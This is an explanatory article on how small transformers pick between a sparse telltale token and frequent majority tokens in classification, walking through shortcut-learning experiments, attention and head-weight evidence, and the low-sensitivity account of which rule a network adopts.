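# How transformers choose between sparse and frequent predictive tokens, and why accuracy collapses when the chosen token shifts

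## Tokens, features and three senses of "rare"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and it processes sequences such as text. One of its simplest uses is classification, in which it assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The network learns the rule connecting text to label through training, which adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Any regularity in the examples that produces this match can serve as the rule.

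Often more than one regularity in the training data predicts the label. Positive and negative reviews, for example, might differ in their balance of praise and complaint, and also in one telltale word that appears in all the positive ones. A network could reach perfect accuracy using either regularity, and the difference would show only on texts where the two give different answers. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) built artificial data of this kind for a very small transformer. In one of their settings, accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the telltale token with the other class's.

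### How a transformer turns text into a label

The network receives its input as a list of *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 tokens when split into characters and 7 when split into words. Current systems mostly use common word fragments such as "ing" and "pre". A token *type* is an entry in the vocabulary, and a *position* is a place in the text that a token fills, so "the cat saw the dog" has five positions but four types.

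An *embedding* is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token type inside the network. A language model learns these numbers during training. Vasudeva and colleagues instead gave each type its own coordinate, so a vocabulary of three would be (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Most transformers also add a vector for the token's position. Without it, as Phuong and Hutter point out, the network treats a text as a "bag of words", in which only which tokens appear and how often can matter.

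*Self-attention* lets the network combine information from different positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as at heart a weighted sum. For each position, the network compares a "query" vector made from the token there with a "key" vector made from each token that position can draw on. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. For example, if the tokens "great", "the" and "dull" have values 1, 0 and −1 and equal scores, the average is 0. If "great" instead has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 0, its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.79 and the average rises to 0.68. Training can therefore change both a token's weight and its value.

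A *linear prediction head* then multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total gives the label. Jurafsky and Martin give an example without attention that starts from six numbers describing a review, including its counts of positive words (3, with weight 2.5) and negative words (2, with weight −5.0). The total, z, is 0.833, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts into a 0.70 probability that the review is positive.

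*Logistic loss*, also known as cross-entropy loss, measures how bad such an output is by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. Raising the probability of the correct label always lowers the loss, so training can keep changing the parameters long after accuracy has reached 100%.

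*Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight in a linear model, the slope is the predicted probability minus the true label (1 or 0), times the value of the feature. Jurafsky and Martin start with all weights at zero and train the model on one positive review, which contains three positive words and two negative ones. The model predicts 0.5, so the slopes are −1.5 and −1.0, and a step at a learning rate of 0.1 produces weights of 0.15 and 0.10.

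The count of *negative* words now has a positive weight. This is a mistake, but the model can't avoid it with only one review, because both counts were nonzero when the label was positive. Only other reviews in which the two counts don't vary together can correct it. If two features always vary together in the training set, the mistake remains.

### Two features, one set of labels

Jurafsky and Martin say a *feature* can be "any property of the input", such as the presence of a word, a count, or a combination of the two. Engineers listed the features by hand in older systems. A transformer builds its own internal features, and researchers describe afterwards which properties of the text its outputs follow. The *predictive power* of a feature is how accurately that feature alone predicts the label in the training data.

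Consider a training set of four very short reviews.

| Review | Label | Day | Praise minus complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: superb cast, lovely score, weak ending | positive | Friday | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Friday: clever, moving, slow | positive | Friday | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Monday: dull plot, clumsy jokes, lovely score | negative | Monday | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Monday: slow, weak, clever | negative | Monday | 1 − 2 = −1 |

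The day predicts every label, and so does the balance of words. If Friday is coded as +1 and Monday as −1, the two features have the same value in every row. A linear model with a weight of 3 on the day and 0 on the balance gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on all four reviews, and so does a model with those weights swapped. Their training accuracy and loss are identical, as they are for any two weights that add up to 3. New reviews from the same source would not distinguish the models either, because Friday and praise would still occur together.

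The two models disagree on a review such as "Monday: superb, moving, slow", which the first labels negative and the second positive. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs that follow a different rule from the training inputs. On a test set with all the days swapped, the first model's OOD accuracy is 0% and the second's is 100%.

A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its prediction changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A model with weights of 2 on the day and 1 on the balance relies on both features, though more on the day, and still gets every swapped review wrong.

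Different ways of measuring a model's reliance on a feature can lead to different conclusions. An influential experiment tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, mostly followed the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this forced choice shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, perhaps only because that cue is more salient. They instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. ResNet50, a standard network, kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture suppressed, but only 28% with local shape suppressed.

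Something close to the weekday example happened with a real benchmark. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT, an early transformer from Google, on a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and must pick which of two statements connects them. BERT reached 77%, three points below untrained people. When Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to understand, BERT still reached 71%. It was using small words in the statements, above all "not", to predict the answer. Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of each item, so that each of these words appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

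Which feature a network uses depends on both how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the second factor *availability*. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label 90% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained on these images favoured the larger shape. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured the circle even when it was less predictive. Size in an image is roughly analogous to the number of positions a token fills in a text, but a result about pixels in a convolutional network may not hold for a transformer.

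Whether the weekday is *spurious* depends on the definition. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) applies the term to patterns that predict the label in training but are irrelevant to the function the model is supposed to learn, and the weekday qualifies. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a stricter test: during training, a spurious feature must carry information about the target that the "core" feature lacks, and after deployment it must carry none. The weekday does not meet this test because the balance of words already fixes every label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, a term that Hermann and colleagues treat as largely synonymous with "spurious".

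*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that, in language, a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label. "Friday" is an example. The paper also shows that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would change the label. This could be true of "not" if it appeared as often in "not bad" as in "not good". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the correct label partly depends on many of the features researchers call spurious, so a model should not ignore them.

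The label "spurious" doesn't fit the data of Vasudeva and colleagues well. Their procedure picks the class at random and then draws both the telltale token and the varied tokens to match it, so neither kind of token is more central to the task. Relying on the telltale token causes errors only because the experimenters reverse it in the test set and leave the other tokens unchanged.

### Few positions, few types, low coverage

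Vasudeva and colleagues call the telltale token "sparse" and the varied tokens "frequent". Both words suggest something about how common a token is, and they could mean three different things.

A feature can be rare because it fills **few positions within an input**. Suppose every review is 200 words long and contains exactly one word of judgement, chosen from several hundred such as "superb", "dreadful" and "charming". The feature fills one position in 200. It is not rare in the other two senses, because hundreds of token types can express it and every review in the training set contains it.

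A feature can depend on **few distinct token types**. Suppose every positive review has forty exclamation marks scattered through it, and every negative review has forty question marks. One token type per class carries all the information about the label, but it appears in every review of its class and makes up a large part of the text.

Finally, a feature can have **low coverage**, meaning that few training examples contain it. For example, 20 of 10,000 reviews might be in Welsh, all of them positive. The Welsh text fills every position in those 20 reviews and involves hundreds of types, but it is absent from the other 9,980.

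Niven and Kao drew part of this distinction for their own data. They defined a cue's "productivity" as how often it points to the right answer when it applies, and its coverage as the share of all cases to which it applies. The single word "not" had wide coverage (64%) but only modest productivity (61%). They counted a cue as applying only when it appeared in one of the two candidate statements. Coverage here has the broader meaning of the share of training examples in which a feature occurs at all.

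The sparse token of the central experiment is rare in the first two senses only. Each class has one sparse type, which fills fewer positions in each input than the frequent tokens do, but every training example contains the sparse token of its class. Across the dataset, a given sparse type is more common on average than a given frequent type, because the frequent tokens are spread over many types. In one setting, each input has three copies of its sparse token and five frequent tokens drawn from a pool of 32 types, 16 per class. If the classes are equally common, a given sparse type occurs 1.5 times per example on average and a given frequent type about 0.16 times. In another setting, with one sparse copy and 17 frequent tokens from a pool of 40 types, the averages are 0.5 and 0.43.

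"Sparse" can also describe a function that uses only a small part of its input, regardless of how often any token occurs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trains transformers on "k-sparse" functions, whose output depends on only *k* of the input's bits. A function that depends on only 3 of 40 bits is sparse in this sense, although all 40 bits are present in every input.

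Low coverage is a separate question because it reduces the number of examples that can train a weight. In a linear model, the gradient of the loss for a weight is the error times the feature's value, so an example that lacks the feature doesn't update that weight. A weight on "is in Welsh" would get updates from only 20 reviews in 10,000, while a weight on the sparse token gets one from every example of its class. A network that comes to depend on the sparse token has therefore seen evidence for it throughout training. Testing whether a network also learns a cue it has seen only a handful of times requires experiments that vary the number of examples containing the cue.

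## The experiment with one sparse token and many frequent tokens

Testing which of two equally good rules a network adopts requires training data in which both rules always give the right label. Real text rarely meets this condition, so Vasudeva and colleagues generated their inputs from an artificial vocabulary, in which they controlled exactly how many tokens indicated each label.

### The vocabulary and the sampling rule

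The vocabulary contains M token types, numbered e1 to eM. The sparse tokens are e1, which belongs to the positive class, and e2, which belongs to the negative class. The next 2m types are the frequent tokens, with odd-numbered types belonging to the positive class and even-numbered types to the negative class. The remaining types are irrelevant and occur equally often in both classes.

Four numbers define a setting, written in the order (n_s, n_f, n_d, m):

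- n_s is the number of copies of the sparse token in each input.
- n_f is the number of frequent tokens in each input.
- n_d is the count margin among the frequent tokens, meaning how many more of them point to the right label than to the wrong one.
- m is the number of frequent types per class.

The procedure for creating an example first picks a label, positive or negative with equal probability. It puts the sparse token of that class in n_s positions. It then adds n_f frequent tokens, of which (n_f + n_d)/2, rounded down, come from the label's class and the rest from the opposite class. Irrelevant tokens fill the other positions. In most settings, every input therefore contains some frequent tokens from the opposite class, but no training input contains the opposite class's sparse token.

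The first of the two main settings, called A here, is (3, 5, 1, 16). Each input is 50 tokens long. With 16 frequent types per class, the frequent tokens run from e3 to e34, and the irrelevant ones start at e35. If the procedure picks the positive label, it might produce this input:

| Number of positions | Tokens | Label they point to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | e1, e1, e1 | positive |
| 3 | e7, e15, e29 | positive |
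| 2 | e10, e22 | negative |
| 42 | various types from e35 upwards | neither |

An equivalent film review would contain the word "Friday" three times, three different words of praise, two different words of complaint and 42 words of filler. A reader could label it correctly by looking for "Friday" or by comparing the number of praise words with the number of complaint words. The second method has a margin of only three to two in every example of setting A, because the procedure fixes these counts and randomizes only the choice of types.

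The second main setting, B, is (1, 17, 7, 20). A positive input has one e1, 12 positive frequent tokens, 5 negative ones and 32 irrelevant ones. The sparse token is less conspicuous than in the first setting and the majority is much clearer, but both rules still give the right label every time.

*Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, illustrated the two kinds of input with invented film reviews. One repeats "awful" three times and contains few other words of judgement. The other contains "dull" and "repetitive" but also a larger and more varied set of compliments, including "stunning" and "breathtaking".

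### The network and its training

The network consists of one self-attention layer with a single attention head, followed by a linear prediction head. Its output for an input X is

Φ(X) = ⟨U, softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V⟩

Each row of X is the vector of the token at that position. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value vectors, and U holds the weights of the prediction head. The angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is positive, the network predicts the positive label.

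The formula becomes easier to interpret because each token type has its own coordinate. U and W_V combine into a single matrix, U W_Vᵀ, which contains a number for each token type: how far attention to that type pushes the output towards the positive label. Call this number the type's *head weight*. The output is then a sum of head weights, each multiplied by the attention that the token receives. (Strictly, the matrix has one row of head weights for each position from which the network attends, but this makes no difference to the argument if the rows are alike.)

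The network can represent both rules, even if attention is uniform and every token receives 1/50 of it. Suppose the head weights are +1 for e1, −1 for e2 and 0 for everything else. The positive example above then scores 3/50. If the weights are instead +1 for each positive frequent type, −1 for each negative frequent type and 0 for everything else, the example scores 1/50. Both scores have the right sign, so an inability to represent the majority rule cannot explain why a network follows the sparse token in setting A.

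Vasudeva and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computing each update from a batch of 100 examples. All the parameters started at small random values.

### The shifted test set

For the shifted test, Vasudeva and colleagues took the sparse token from the opposite class and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. In the example above, e2 would replace all three copies of e1, but the label would remain positive and the frequent tokens would still support it by three to two.

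The experimenters swap the sparse token instead of removing it, so the shifted input contains evidence for the wrong label. If they removed it, a network that used only this token would have to guess. As with the swapped weekdays, a network that follows only the sparse token should score 0%, and one that follows only the majority should score 100%. The training data favours neither rule, because both give the same label on every training example.

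### Results in six settings

In setting A, OOD accuracy fell to 0. A network that had failed to learn would have scored about 50%, so this one must have been following the swapped token consistently. In setting B, Vasudeva and colleagues report that accuracy on the shifted test set "remains high", but they give no exact figure in the text. They conclude that the network relied on the sparse token in A and on the frequent tokens in B. Their explanation is that it chose the rule with the lower sensitivity, meaning the one whose answer is less likely to change when a random token replaces one token of the input.

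An appendix adds four settings, two of each kind, with the same pattern of results. The last two columns of the table below show how often a single token type occurs, derived from the sampling rule.

| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | Frequent tokens for the right and wrong label | Tokens the network relied on | Copies of a given sparse type per example, on average | Copies of a given frequent type per example, on average |
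|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 6) | 2 and 1 | sparse | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| A: (3, 5, 1, 16) | 3 and 2 | sparse | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| (3, 7, 1, 28) | 4 and 3 | sparse | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| (1, 7, 7, 10) | 7 and 0 | frequent | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B: (1, 17, 7, 20) | 12 and 5 | frequent | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| (1, 32, 7, 36) | 19 and 13 | frequent | 0.5 | 0.44 |

In both the third and fourth rows, each input has seven frequent tokens, yet the network relied on the sparse token in one setting and the frequent tokens in the other. The number of frequent tokens per input therefore can't determine the outcome on its own.

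Some of the settings are slightly irregular. The definition of the data requires more frequent than sparse tokens in each input, but the setting in the first row has three of each. In the last row, 32 + 7 is odd, so rounding down produces a margin of 6 instead of 7. The fourth row is the most unusual, because its inputs contain no frequent tokens of the wrong class. Any one frequent token is then enough to identify the label, so the network doesn't need to find the majority class. The result in that row is therefore weaker evidence about counting than the results for B and for the last row, where the inputs contain frequent tokens of both classes.

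### Which token is more common

The counts rule out the explanation for setting B that the names "sparse" and "frequent" suggest, which is that the network learns whichever token it encounters most often.

The averages in the table are n_s/2 for a sparse type and n_f/(2m) for a frequent type. Over 1,000 training examples, that is about 1,500 copies of e1 and 156 of e3 in A, and about 500 copies of e1 and 425 of e3 in B.

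The sparse type is the more common one in all six settings, yet the network follows the frequent tokens in three of them. If the network always learned the most common type, it would follow the sparse token in all six.

Counting every occurrence overstates how predictive the frequent tokens are, since some of their copies appear under the wrong label. A better measure comes from *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025), a theoretical study of a similar network with one softmax attention layer and a linear head. It subtracts a token's count in negative sequences from its count in positive ones, then divides by the total number of tokens in the dataset. A common token scores zero if it occurs equally often in both classes.

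In setting A, the training set has 50,000 tokens. About 1,500 of them are e1, all in positive examples, so e1 scores 0.03. A positive frequent type such as e3 occurs about 94 times in positive examples and 63 times in negative ones, a difference of 31, so it scores about 0.0006. The sparse token's score is 48 times as high. In setting B, e1 scores 0.01 and e3 scores 0.0035, so the ratio is nearly three.

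Even on this measure, no single frequent type in B scores as high as the sparse token, so the frequent tokens must outweigh it as a group. The scores of all 20 positive frequent types in B add up to 0.07, seven times the score of e1. In A, the scores of the 16 positive frequent types add up to only 0.01, a third of the score of e1. These ratios come directly from the design, which sets three copies of the sparse token against a margin of one in A, and one copy against a margin of seven in B.

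### Evidence from inside the network

The accuracy figures alone are compatible with a network that doesn't choose between sparse and frequent tokens. Suppose the network gives every predictive token the same weight and attends to all of them equally. On a shifted input in setting A, the three swapped tokens count against the right label and the majority supports it by one, so the total is −2 and the answer is wrong. In setting B, the total is −1 + 7 = 6, so the answer is right. This rule would score 0% in A and 100% in B.

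Vasudeva and colleagues also looked inside the trained network, which helps to separate these possibilities. In one measurement, they compared the head weights with a template for each rule. The sparse template has +1 for e1, −1 for e2 and 0 for all other types. The frequent template has +1 for each positive frequent type, −1 for each negative one and 0 for the rest. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are orthogonal. The head weights had a similarity close to 1 with the sparse template in A and with the frequent template in B.

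In setting A, a similarity close to 1 with the sparse template means that the head gave the individual frequent types very little weight. The equal-weight network described above would have a similarity of only 0.24, because its weights would also cover 32 frequent types.

The same measurement is much less informative in B. The two sparse types account for only 2 of the 42 nonzero weights in an equal-weight network, so such a network would have a similarity of 0.98 with the frequent template. The network in B could therefore have given e1 as much weight as any frequent type, and the reported value would be almost the same. B shows that the frequent tokens together outweigh the sparse token, but the network may well have learned to use the sparse token too. Reporting the head weights of e1 and e2 separately would show whether it did.

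Vasudeva and colleagues also added up the softmax attention scores separately for the sparse, frequent and irrelevant tokens. The sparse tokens had the highest total in A, and the frequent tokens had the highest in B.

These totals are sums over positions, so a group that fills more positions tends to have a larger total before the network learns anything. A fair baseline is a network that has not learned where to attend and spreads its attention evenly.

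| Share of attention if it is uniform | Sparse tokens | Frequent tokens | Irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 6% | 10% | 84% |
| Setting B | 2% | 34% | 64% |

In A, uniform attention would favour the frequent tokens over the sparse ones by 5 to 3, and the irrelevant tokens would receive far more than either. For the sparse tokens to receive the most attention in total, each copy must receive more than 14 times as much as the average irrelevant token, which requires a score about 2.6 higher before the softmax. Training must therefore have shifted attention heavily toward the sparse token.

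In B, uniform attention would already favour the frequent tokens over the sparse one by 17 to 1. It would also give 64% of attention to the irrelevant tokens and 34% to the frequent ones, so the frequent tokens could only come first if each received nearly twice as much attention as an irrelevant token. Their ranking first therefore shows that training moved attention away from the irrelevant tokens. But a network that doubled its attention to every predictive token, including the sparse one, would produce the same ranking. The attention totals in B are thus weak evidence that the network preferred frequent tokens to the sparse token, a problem that averaging attention per token would have avoided. The totals are even weaker evidence in the setting with 32 frequent tokens, because uniform attention would already rank the frequent tokens first.

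### Limits of the design

The network has one layer and no pretraining, whereas most applied transformers have many layers and learn from large amounts of general text before they encounter a classification task. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data could alter the biases they describe, and so could the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. They compared SGD with Adam, a popular alternative, in a separate experiment on image classification, and describe the sensitivity of the two resulting models as quite similar. That result gives some support to their general claim, but the experiment didn't test whether a network trained with Adam would follow the same tokens in settings A and B.

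The result probably also depends on the tokens being one-hot. All pairs of token types are equally dissimilar at the start, so learning about e3 helps the network little with e5. In a pretrained model, "superb" and "lovely" would have similar embeddings, and a few examples with one word could teach the model something about the other. Real words of praise might therefore be easier to learn as a group than this experiment's frequent tokens, which would make the sparse token's success in A harder to reproduce with ordinary text.

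Both features also predict the label perfectly, and the count margin is fixed within each setting. Some real reviews are full of praise while others are evenly balanced, and a telltale word would be missing from many of them or appear under the wrong label. A network trained on such data would make errors with either rule, and those errors would affect how much weight each feature received. The experiment removes this influence to isolate the network's own preference, so it can't show how much accuracy a network would give up to keep using the sparse token.

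The most serious limit is that the six settings contain only two combinations of n_s and n_d. The input has either three copies of the sparse token and a frequent-token margin of one, or one copy and a nominal margin of seven. Vasudeva and colleagues report no setting with three copies and a margin of seven, or with one copy and a margin of one, so we can't tell whether the network changed its behaviour because the sparse token had fewer copies or because the frequent tokens had a larger margin. The settings also don't show where between these two points the change happens, or whether it is sudden. Any theory that predicts the sparse token for three copies against a margin of one, and the frequent tokens for one copy against a margin of six or seven, fits all six results equally well.

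## Low sensitivity as an explanation of which token wins

Vasudeva and colleagues attribute all six results to a bias towards rules with low *sensitivity*. Sensitivity was originally defined for functions on bit strings, where it is easy to calculate by hand.

### Sensitivity on strings of bits

A *Boolean function* takes a string of n bits and gives one of two answers. Its sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped alone. The mean over all 2ⁿ strings is the function's *average sensitivity*. Dividing this by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the answer, which allows comparison across string lengths.

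*Parity* is whether the number of ones in a string is even. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every string of length n has sensitivity n, the highest value possible.

*Majority* computes whether a string has more ones than zeros. The string 10110 has three ones, and flipping any of them gives the zeros a majority, while flipping a zero doesn't change the output, so its sensitivity is 3. Strings with two ones also have sensitivity 3, because flipping any of their three zeros gives the ones a majority. Strings with two or three ones make up 20 of the 32 five-bit strings. In the other 12, the majority is too large for one flip to overturn, so the sensitivity is 0. The average sensitivity is therefore 20 × 3/32 = 1.875.

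*First* simply returns the first bit. Exactly one flip changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1 on every string.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 5 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Chance that one random flip changes the answer, 101 bits | Share of strings that no single flip affects, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | 101 | 100% | 0% |
| Majority | 1.875 | 8.0 | 8% | 84% |
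| First | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0% |

Majority's average sensitivity grows roughly with the square root of n, so it shrinks as a fraction of the length. All of that sensitivity comes from near ties, which are fairly unusual among long random strings, but every training input in setting A is a near tie.

### From bits to tokens

A bit can only flip one way, but any other token in the vocabulary can replace a token. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore average over random replacements. For inputs of T tokens, their definition is

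S = (1/T) × the sum, over all T positions, of the probability that a random replacement at that position changes the predicted label

In the artificial data, the replacement is equally likely to be any type in the vocabulary. Sensitivity is also averaged over the inputs in the dataset instead of all possible inputs, so the same rule can have different sensitivities on different data. The majority rule for frequent tokens is quite sensitive in setting A, where the margin is one, and has no sensitivity in setting B, where the margin is seven.

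In each of the six settings, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but one has lower sensitivity by this definition, and the network learns that one. They conclude that the network is biased towards low sensitivity.

The experiment also separates a bias toward low sensitivity from a bias toward rules with few inputs. The two would often look alike, because a Boolean function that depends on only k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. If the network favoured rules that use few tokens, it would follow the sparse token in every setting, but it doesn't in the three settings with only one copy.

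### The calculation

The sparse rule compares the number of copies of e1 and e2. A positive input in setting A has three copies of e1 and none of e2. Replacing one e1 with e2 narrows this lead the most, but e1 still leads two to one. No single replacement can change the label, so the sensitivity is exactly 0.

The majority rule is much more fragile there. Suppose an input has *a* frequent tokens that match its label and a − 1 that oppose it. Two kinds of replacement remove the majority:

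- Any token that is not of a matching frequent type replaces one of the *a* matching tokens. The probability of drawing such a token is 1 − m/M, where m is the number of frequent types per class and M is the size of the vocabulary.
- An opposing frequent token replaces an irrelevant or sparse token. There are T − n_f such positions, and the probability of drawing an opposing type is m/M.

Some of these replacements reverse the majority and others produce a tie. If a tie counts as a change, the sensitivity is

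S = (1/T)[a(1 − m/M) + (T − n_f)m/M]

In setting A, T is 50, n_f is 5, a is 3 and m is 16. Vasudeva and colleagues do not state M, but a vocabulary of 59 types reproduces their published values for all three settings with a margin of one. The middle columns below give the two terms inside the square brackets.

| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | Replacing a matching token | Replacing an irrelevant or sparse token | Sensitivity of the majority rule |
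|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 6) | 1.80 | 4.78 | 0.1315 |
| A: (3, 5, 1, 16) | 2.19 | 12.20 | 0.2878 |
| (3, 7, 1, 28) | 2.10 | 20.41 | 0.4502 |

In setting A, about 85% of the majority rule's sensitivity comes from replacing tokens that the rule ignores. The random replacement is often an opposing frequent token, because those types make up 16/59 of the assumed vocabulary. If the vocabulary had ten times as many types and the extra ones were all irrelevant, the sensitivity would fall from 0.288 to 0.083. The majority rule would still be more sensitive than the sparse rule, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the replacement vocabulary.

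The ranking reverses in the settings with one copy of the sparse token. A single replacement can reduce the frequent tokens' margin by at most two, so a margin of six or seven always stays positive and the majority rule has a sensitivity of 0. The sparse rule fails if almost anything replaces the one copy, and it produces a tie if the opposite class's sparse token appears anywhere else. Vasudeva and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.0339 for this rule in all three settings.

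This last figure doesn't quite fit the inferred vocabulary of 59 types, for which the same calculation gives 0.0363. The setting with 36 frequent types per class needs a vocabulary of at least 75, so 59 can't be the size in every setting. These discrepancies are too small to change which rule has the lower sensitivity.

### Rules that tie at zero

The experiment did not test a single sparse copy with a frequent-token margin of one. With the rest of setting A unchanged, the sensitivities would be about 0.036 for the sparse rule and 0.288 for the majority rule, so the calculation predicts that the network would follow the sparse token.

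The theory makes no prediction for three sparse copies and a margin of seven, because both rules have a sensitivity of 0. A single replacement can't overturn a count with a margin of at least three, so the sensitivity is 0 whether the margin is three or thirty.

In setting A, a rule that gives every predictive token the same weight has a combined margin of 3 + 1 = 4 on every training input, so its sensitivity is also 0. Low sensitivity can therefore explain why the network didn't use the frequent tokens alone, but not why its head weights closely matched the sparse rule rather than the equal-weight one.

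The low-sensitivity argument works best if the network has only two rules to choose from. In practice, the network can mix them in any proportion, and many mixtures are equally insensitive. Some other property of training must determine which mixture the network learns.

### Evidence from random and trained networks

Evidence for a low-sensitivity bias predates the token experiment. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), older networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. When untrained networks had random weights between −10 and 10, the transformers were far more likely than the LSTMs to compute a function of very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still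 lower.

An argument from Bayes' theorem makes untrained networks relevant. If a network were trained by drawing random weights until one draw fit the data, each function that fits would turn up in proportion to how often random weights produce it, so the result would usually be a low-sensitivity function. Gradient descent doesn't search this way, but the paper cites evidence that it reaches particular functions with probabilities roughly similar to those of random drawing.

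The same paper also tested trained networks, in an experiment closer to the choice between two token rules. It trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels, which a huge number of functions fit equally well. Both reached zero training error, but the transformers learned functions of much lower sensitivity. In both, sensitivity increased during training. When the task was a function of a few bits and 10% of the labels were wrong, the transformers still generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels.

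### Why a transformer might have this bias

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed that the difficulty arises because attention computes a weighted average. When the weights are spread over n tokens, changing one token moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must turn each of these small changes into a different answer.

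It can do this with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies small differences. But this requires precise parameter values, and a slight random change to them usually destroys the effect.

Hahn and Rofin make this precise using *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a random step of fixed size in the parameters. They prove that, for sufficiently wide networks, sharpness on long inputs stays above roughly half the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, even for arbitrarily small steps. For parity, this bound is close to 1/2. The parameters of a transformer that computes parity are therefore an isolated point in parameter space, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

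Average sensitivity divided by length n shrinks as 1/√n for majority and as 1/n for the first-bit function. Both bounds fall to zero, so the theorem explains why parity is difficult but does not rank a majority rule against a rule based on one token. The small network in the central experiment also has no layer normalisation, which the mechanism depends on.

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a result they call a weak *spectral bias*. Any function on bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of those bits, and the *degree* of each term is the number of bits in its subset. In an idealised model of training, each term has an eigenvalue, and the network learns terms with larger eigenvalues faster. They show that the eigenvalue never increases as the degree rises through the odd numbers or through the even numbers. Low-degree terms have low sensitivity, so learning them first biases the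 network towards low sensitivity.

The result is weak because it doesn't compare odd degrees with even ones and allows all the eigenvalues in a series to be equal. Unlike the network in the experiment, the idealised model has infinitely wide layers and uses linear attention instead of softmax. Its parameters also stay so close to their starting values that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, an approximation known as the *kernel regime*.

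The approximation is doubtful in setting A, where training changed the network's attention a great deal. Even if it held, the theorem couldn't predict which individual bits the network will learn first, because every single-bit term has the same eigenvalue. It therefore couldn't predict whether the network will learn the sparse token before the frequent ones.

### Comparisons with other designs

For real images and text, Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to one image patch or one token's embedding instead of replacing it, so the altered input stays close to the original. They compare vision transformers (ViTs), which treat an image as a sequence of patches, with convolutional networks (CNNs) and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have neither convolution nor attention. For text, they compare LSTMs with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and train both from scratch.

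| Data | Sensitivity of transformers | Sensitivity of other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.0050 and 0.0014 (two ViTs) | 0.0827 (ResNet-18), 0.0829 (ConvMixer), 0.3673 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 0.0098 (ViT) | 0.0453 (CNN), 0.0505 and 0.0559 (two MLPs) |
| ImageNet, pretrained models | 0.0191 (ViT) | 0.0342 (ConvNeXt, a CNN) |
| MRPC, pairs of sentences | 0.002 (RoBERTa) | 0.15 (LSTM) |
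| QQP, pairs of questions | 0.03 (RoBERTa) | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The transformer is the least sensitive network in every row. ConvMixer is a useful control because it also divides images into patches but has no attention. Its sensitivity is close to ResNet-18's, so using patches doesn't explain why ViTs score lower.

Transformers are less sensitive, but the size of the gap depends on the type of noise. With noise on single patches of CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18's sensitivity is about 16 times that of the smaller-scale ViT. With weaker noise spread over the whole image, ResNet-18 scores 0.0172 and the ViT 0.0082, a ratio of about two. On QQP, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.2. Vasudeva and colleagues recommend noise on single tokens because it separates transformers from other designs more clearly. But if they chose the measure for that reason, a large gap on it is weaker evidence that the designs differ.

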